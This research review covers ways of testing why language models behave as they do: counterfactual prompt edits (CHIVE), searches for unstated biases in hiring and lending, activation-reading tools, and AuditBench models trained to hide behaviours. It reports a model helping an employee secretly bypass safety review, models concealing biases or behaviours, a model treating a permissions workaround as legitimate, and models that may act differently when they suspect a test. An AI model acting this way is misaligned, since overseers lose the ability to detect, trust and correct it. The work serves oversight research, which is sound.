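In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function, randomNum, with inputs named max and min. The function multiplies max by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds min. When max is 10 and min is 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

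The other experiments tested rival explanations.

| Edit | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both inputs a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Rename the inputs upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the inputs do | 73% |
| Remove the surrounding program | 93% |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% |

The names apparently mislead Gemma because together they suggest the limits of a range. The investigator also considered whether Gemma was avoiding bugs to seem helpful, and rejected this because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so the evidence against this explanation is weaker than the investigator's rejection implies. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as ground truth, and score their tests only against the measured effects of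 edits.

In another case, closer to what overseers worry about, a model helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The investigation traced this to a line in the system prompt that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". A person checking the prompt for dangerous instructions would probably have passed over that line. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often CHIVE finds anything so serious.

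To test whether others can predict such results, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues turn each investigation into up to four claims that a given edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims in between. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of the change is at most 13 points, so a claim about an edit with no effect would almost never count as true. If an edit really lowers the rate from 65 to 35 per cent, the claim about it has about an 11 per cent chance of counting as false.

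An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Opus fees, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Working through 4,714 prompts cost about $3,300 and produced at least 1,700 verified investigations. The open model Qwen3.5 ran successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price. Rare behaviour is a bigger obstacle than cost. If a model sabotages 1 per cent of its responses to a prompt, a batch of 30 has only a 26 per cent chance of containing a sabotaged response, and CHIVE would not investigate it.

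### Causes missing from the chain of thought

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on. One user listed 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and explained in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although it was just as famous. Fame may still have played a part, and putting an obscure show first would help test this.

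In another case, a user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In its reasoning, the model didn't discuss how to portray him in 27 of the 30, and treated his neutrality as a fact in the other three. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only 3 of 30 responses described a peace-seeker. An overseer who read the reasoning could not have predicted that the model would ignore the request, even though the model gave no false cause.

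These are selected examples, and the researchers leave a systematic count to future work. Picking the first item on a list is harmless when the items are shows, but it would matter if they were job applicants.

### Searching for unstated biases

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that race and gender influenced models' hiring decisions without the models disclosing it. They gave models real CVs with names that signalled race and gender, and told them not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, four open models showed a racial gap in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. The gap grew to as much as 11 points when the prompt included an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured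 Black and female candidates.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet invited Black and female candidates to interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined its reasoning for the 63 CVs on which the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no acknowledgement of either factor. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, but chance would not produce such a consistent advantage for the same groups.

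Karvonen and Marks knew which factors to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate that choice. A language model reads 30 job applications, loan files or university applications and proposes concepts that might affect decisions, without seeing any decisions. For each concept, it then writes two versions of many more files, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes it. The model under study decides on both versions, and the researchers compute

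(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of files the model accepts only with the concept, and c is the number it accepts only without it. If edits change decisions equally often in both directions, the result is close to zero, so random changes don't look like a bias. The researchers then discard any concept that appears as a reason in the model's reasoning for more than 30 per cent of the changed decisions.

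In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. When the decision changed with the applicant's religion, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

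With 2,500 files, the reported p-value implies that religion changed roughly 355 decisions, about 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against it. If the 131 reflect randomness or changes in wording, a similar number of the 224 probably do too. The search is therefore good evidence of a bias on average, but much weaker evidence of why any one applicant was refused.

The table shows the main preferences that Arcuschin and colleagues found in seven models.

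| Task | Preference that the reasoning rarely cited | Models | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority applicants | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

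One model also favoured Spanish speakers for a software job that required no second language. A third of the reported effects have 95 per cent intervals that include zero, so the pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single figure. A second model had rejected 42 per cent of the proposed concepts because the edits also changed something else, and some confounded edits probably remain. A preference for formal writing may be fair, so someone still has to judge each result.

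Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by telling Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The search detected 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because the model that checks the reasoning misclassified ordinary financial terms as an admission of bias. When they told Gemma to state its biases openly, the search correctly discarded all 40.

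The search can also miss a bias when a model mentions a factor and dismisses it, because the researchers count this as citing the factor. Grok 4.1 Fast often described an applicant's background as irrelevant to the loan. No unstated biases remained for Grok in admissions, although Arcuschin and colleagues say that the underlying biases still exist. An overseer should therefore also examine the factors a model describes as irrelevant.

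CHIVE would miss nearly all of these biases. A shift of 4 points is far below its 15-point limit for a false claim, and reliably detecting one from a single prompt would take about 2,450 responses per version when the rate is near 50 per cent. Arcuschin and colleagues can detect small biases because they combine results from up to 2,500 files. A bank that wants to know whether its model treats a group differently needs many files, while a developer investigating one alarming conversation can start with 30 responses.

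### Reading a model's internal state

An overseer with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested three tools for interpreting activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into features with short labels.

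A predictor model read a conversation and estimated the probability that one of CHIVE's claims about it was true. It did this with the conversation alone, and again with up to five calls to one of the tools. The table shows the predictor's AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
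|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers got the same result for Qwen3-8B, with and without its chain of thought. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

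The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but these were already in the predictor's input conversation. The predictor needed the link between them, and the natural-language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 3 of 479 true claims.

Sometimes a tool pointed to the wrong cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied this name from the default setting of an unrelated function, and changing that default ended the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name and that the default didn't matter. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

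Tools of this kind helped in some earlier tests on models trained to hide a behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An investigator model questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary questioning alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs.

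Tools that read or alter activations helped only with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On this group, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had the same training against confessing but had learned from example conversations, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by almost 4 points. The best tool, which reached 58 per cent overall, used a helper model rather than activations. The helper wrote many fragments of text for the target to continue, and the continuations revealed the behaviour.

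The two studies may have reached different results because their tools had to find different things. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces of it in unrelated conversations. In one group of AuditBench models that were hostile to AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder showed features about regulation during general questioning, and the investigator's success rose from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. In CHIVE's conversations, the cause is already in the prompt among many other details, so a list of active concepts doesn't show which one mattered.

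### Training models on the results

CHIVE's experiments can also teach a model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000, which came from investigations the larger model had run on itself. They then tested both on planted cues that were not in the training data, asking each model to predict whether removing a user's opinion or a suggested exam answer would change its response.

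| Model and cue | Said yes when the cue mattered: before / after | Said yes when it didn't: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 82% | 100% / 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested exam answer | 99% / 83% | 99% / 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 11% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, suggested exam answer | 19% / 45% | 1% / 1% |

Before training, the smaller model always or almost always answered yes, so its answers were uninformative. The larger model still misses most influences after training, but it hardly ever reports a false one. An overseer could therefore take an influence it reports seriously, but should not be reassured when it answers no.

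On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the same conversations. Anyone who can run the model can also test the edit directly. A model that could name a cause nobody had thought of would be more useful, but training for that worked less well. When the larger model was asked why it had given an answer, training raised its accuracy in crediting or ruling out the cue from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model didn't improve.

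### The dispute over self-knowledge

Overseers have a special reason to ask a model for explanations if it has information about itself that no outsider can get. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for such an advantage by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. When they repeated the experiment with claims about Llama, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did.

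*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had reported the opposite in February 2026. A model's own explanations helped predictors slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

The two designs gave the outside model very different amounts of information. In the February study, it saw one case and one answer before writing its explanation, so it could not determine which facts the target model usually weighs most heavily. In the CHIVE experiment, it learned from thousands of measured examples of the target's behaviour. A model may therefore explain itself better than an outside model that has seen only one of its answers, but no better than one that has learned from many examples of its behaviour.

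The tasks and models also differed. The February study tested prose explanations, mostly about table rows written as text, for the strongest models in five families. The CHIVE experiment tested yes-or-no predictions about odd behaviour in open conversation, for two small models. Some of the February advantage may come from models seeing their own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which had no chain of thought, also showed an advantage.

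The February advantage may also be too small for the later experiment to detect. It was 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement in prediction that was achieved. For predictors that are right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time without an explanation, that is about 0.5 to 1.2 points of accuracy. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Opus on the same claims, the 95 per cent interval extended about 2 points either side of the estimate. Their scale is different, but an advantage of one point could easily have gone unnoticed.

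They can't fully explain why Li and colleagues (2026) did find an advantage on planted cues with the same two models. One suggestion is that a model has to learn its general habits before it can use any private information, and that this takes more data when the behaviours are more varied.

### Experiments with human readers

People may use counterfactuals differently from AI overseers, and most experiments with people use tables. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict whether an app would classify drivers as over the alcohol limit, based on five facts such as weight and the amount drunk. In the first part, volunteers made a prediction, learned the app's decision and saw one of three texts. The counterfactual text stated that a driver would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 5. The causal text stated that he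 was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and the control text gave only the decision. In the second part, the volunteers predicted decisions about new drivers without help.

Volunteers who had seen counterfactuals predicted better than the control group but no better than those who had seen causal explanations. Yet they reported more satisfaction and trust than the causal group. They also found explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, easier to understand than explanations about amounts. The extra trust is a risk for oversight, because overseers may check less even though their predictions are no more accurate.

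Other studies don't consistently find this pattern. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably increase their trust. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) compared counterfactuals for single cases with ones that cover a group of similar cases. Confidence, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly overall, though they tended to be higher with the group version.

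Overseers need to spot errors and improper reasons, but few experiments measure how well they do so. Warren and colleagues describe one in which people used a simulated app for insulin doses. Explanations that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative made people feel they understood the app better, but people did not predict its advice any better and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. In a more encouraging study, explanations of how changing an input would change the decision were better than other kinds at helping people notice unfair treatment in particular cases.

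There is also little evidence. A review that Warren and colleagues cite found that only 21 per cent of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation included any test with users. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* adds four experiments with a similar two-part design, which also used tables of facts. In the language model experiments described earlier, people predicted answers better after reading a model's explanation, but those explanations were not counterfactual. None of these studies asked people to find a reason that a language model had concealed.

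A direct test would give reviewers a set of hiring decisions made by a model, some influenced by the candidate's name. One group would see the model's reasoning, and another would also see how each decision changed with a different name. The second group would probably find more of the biased decisions, but it might also mistake random changes for bias, so the test should count false accusations too.

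### Causes that a prompt edit can miss

An edit can reveal a cause only if someone thinks of making it. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues can't find a bias unless its proposing model or a person suggests it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues argue that once someone has noticed a behaviour, guessing its cause is rarely the hard part. They described four puzzling behaviours, such as answering an English prompt in Russian, to two Claude models. Researchers had earlier used a natural-language autoencoder to trace these behaviours to their causes. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

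Four cases is a small sample, and someone had already spotted the behaviour in each. In AuditBench, the investigator also had to discover the behaviour, and with ordinary questioning did so within ten guesses in only about a third of runs.

An edit may also make a prompt look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Mayne, Kang and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models knew they were being evaluated, even though most of their cases came from real records. The model can't compare the edited prompt with the original, because each run starts afresh. An overseer can make several natural-looking versions of the same edit and check whether the model mentions being tested more often in some versions than in others, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. In the hiring results, the bias was nearly absent until the prompt included details of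 a real employer. An overseer who had used only the simpler prompt would have found almost no bias, though this doesn't prove that the models recognised that prompt as a test.

A model may behave well because it believes, without saying so, that it is being tested. To check this with prompts, an overseer would need a scenario that the model takes to be real. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Marks points out that such a scenario is hard to create when it has to offer a chance to kill someone. Another difficult case is a response with a flaw that the model knows about but is too subtle for people to notice. Marks expects tools that read activations to be most useful in such cases. Marks counts their failure on CHIVE's easier cases as evidence against them, but not as a direct test of the use where they are most promising.

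Anthropic already uses such tools to support statements about what a model believed, for example that it thought a workaround to its permissions was legitimate. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues observe that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had thought the workaround was illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

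One such experiment edits the activations instead of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender. They averaged a model's activations over texts about each of two groups and took the difference as a direction, u. They then changed every activation v to

v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 1 and 3, then b is 2, and an activation at 2.8 moves to 2 without changing at right angles to u. This edit reduced the hiring gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, which would be hard to remove from a CV without losing relevant information.

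A similar edit might remove a model's belief that it is being tested. But Karvonen and Marks had texts that clearly differed in race or gender, and it is harder to collect texts that we know a model does or doesn't take for a test. An edit to activations can also be confounded. Theirs lowered one small model's score on a general knowledge exam by 3.7 points, so it must have affected more than race and gender.

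Finally, an input that triggers bad behaviour doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve. The line about being bold may have led the model to help the employee because the model had the goal of weakening oversight, or because it interpreted boldness as doing whatever the user asked. An overseer can tell these explanations apart by keeping the line and changing the employee's goal. If the model is just doing what the user asks, it should be equally willing to help the employee strengthen the safety review. If it is trying to weaken oversight, it should resist that request, and should look for other ways to avoid the review once the line is removed.

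A developer can delete the line without settling this, but needs to settle it before assuming that the deletion has solved the problem. Even consistent results across many scenarios would leave some doubt about a model that can recognise tests and adjust its behaviour to pass them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues studied models with no clear incentive to mislead, and they leave open whether explanations are as informative when a model is trying to hide its reasons.
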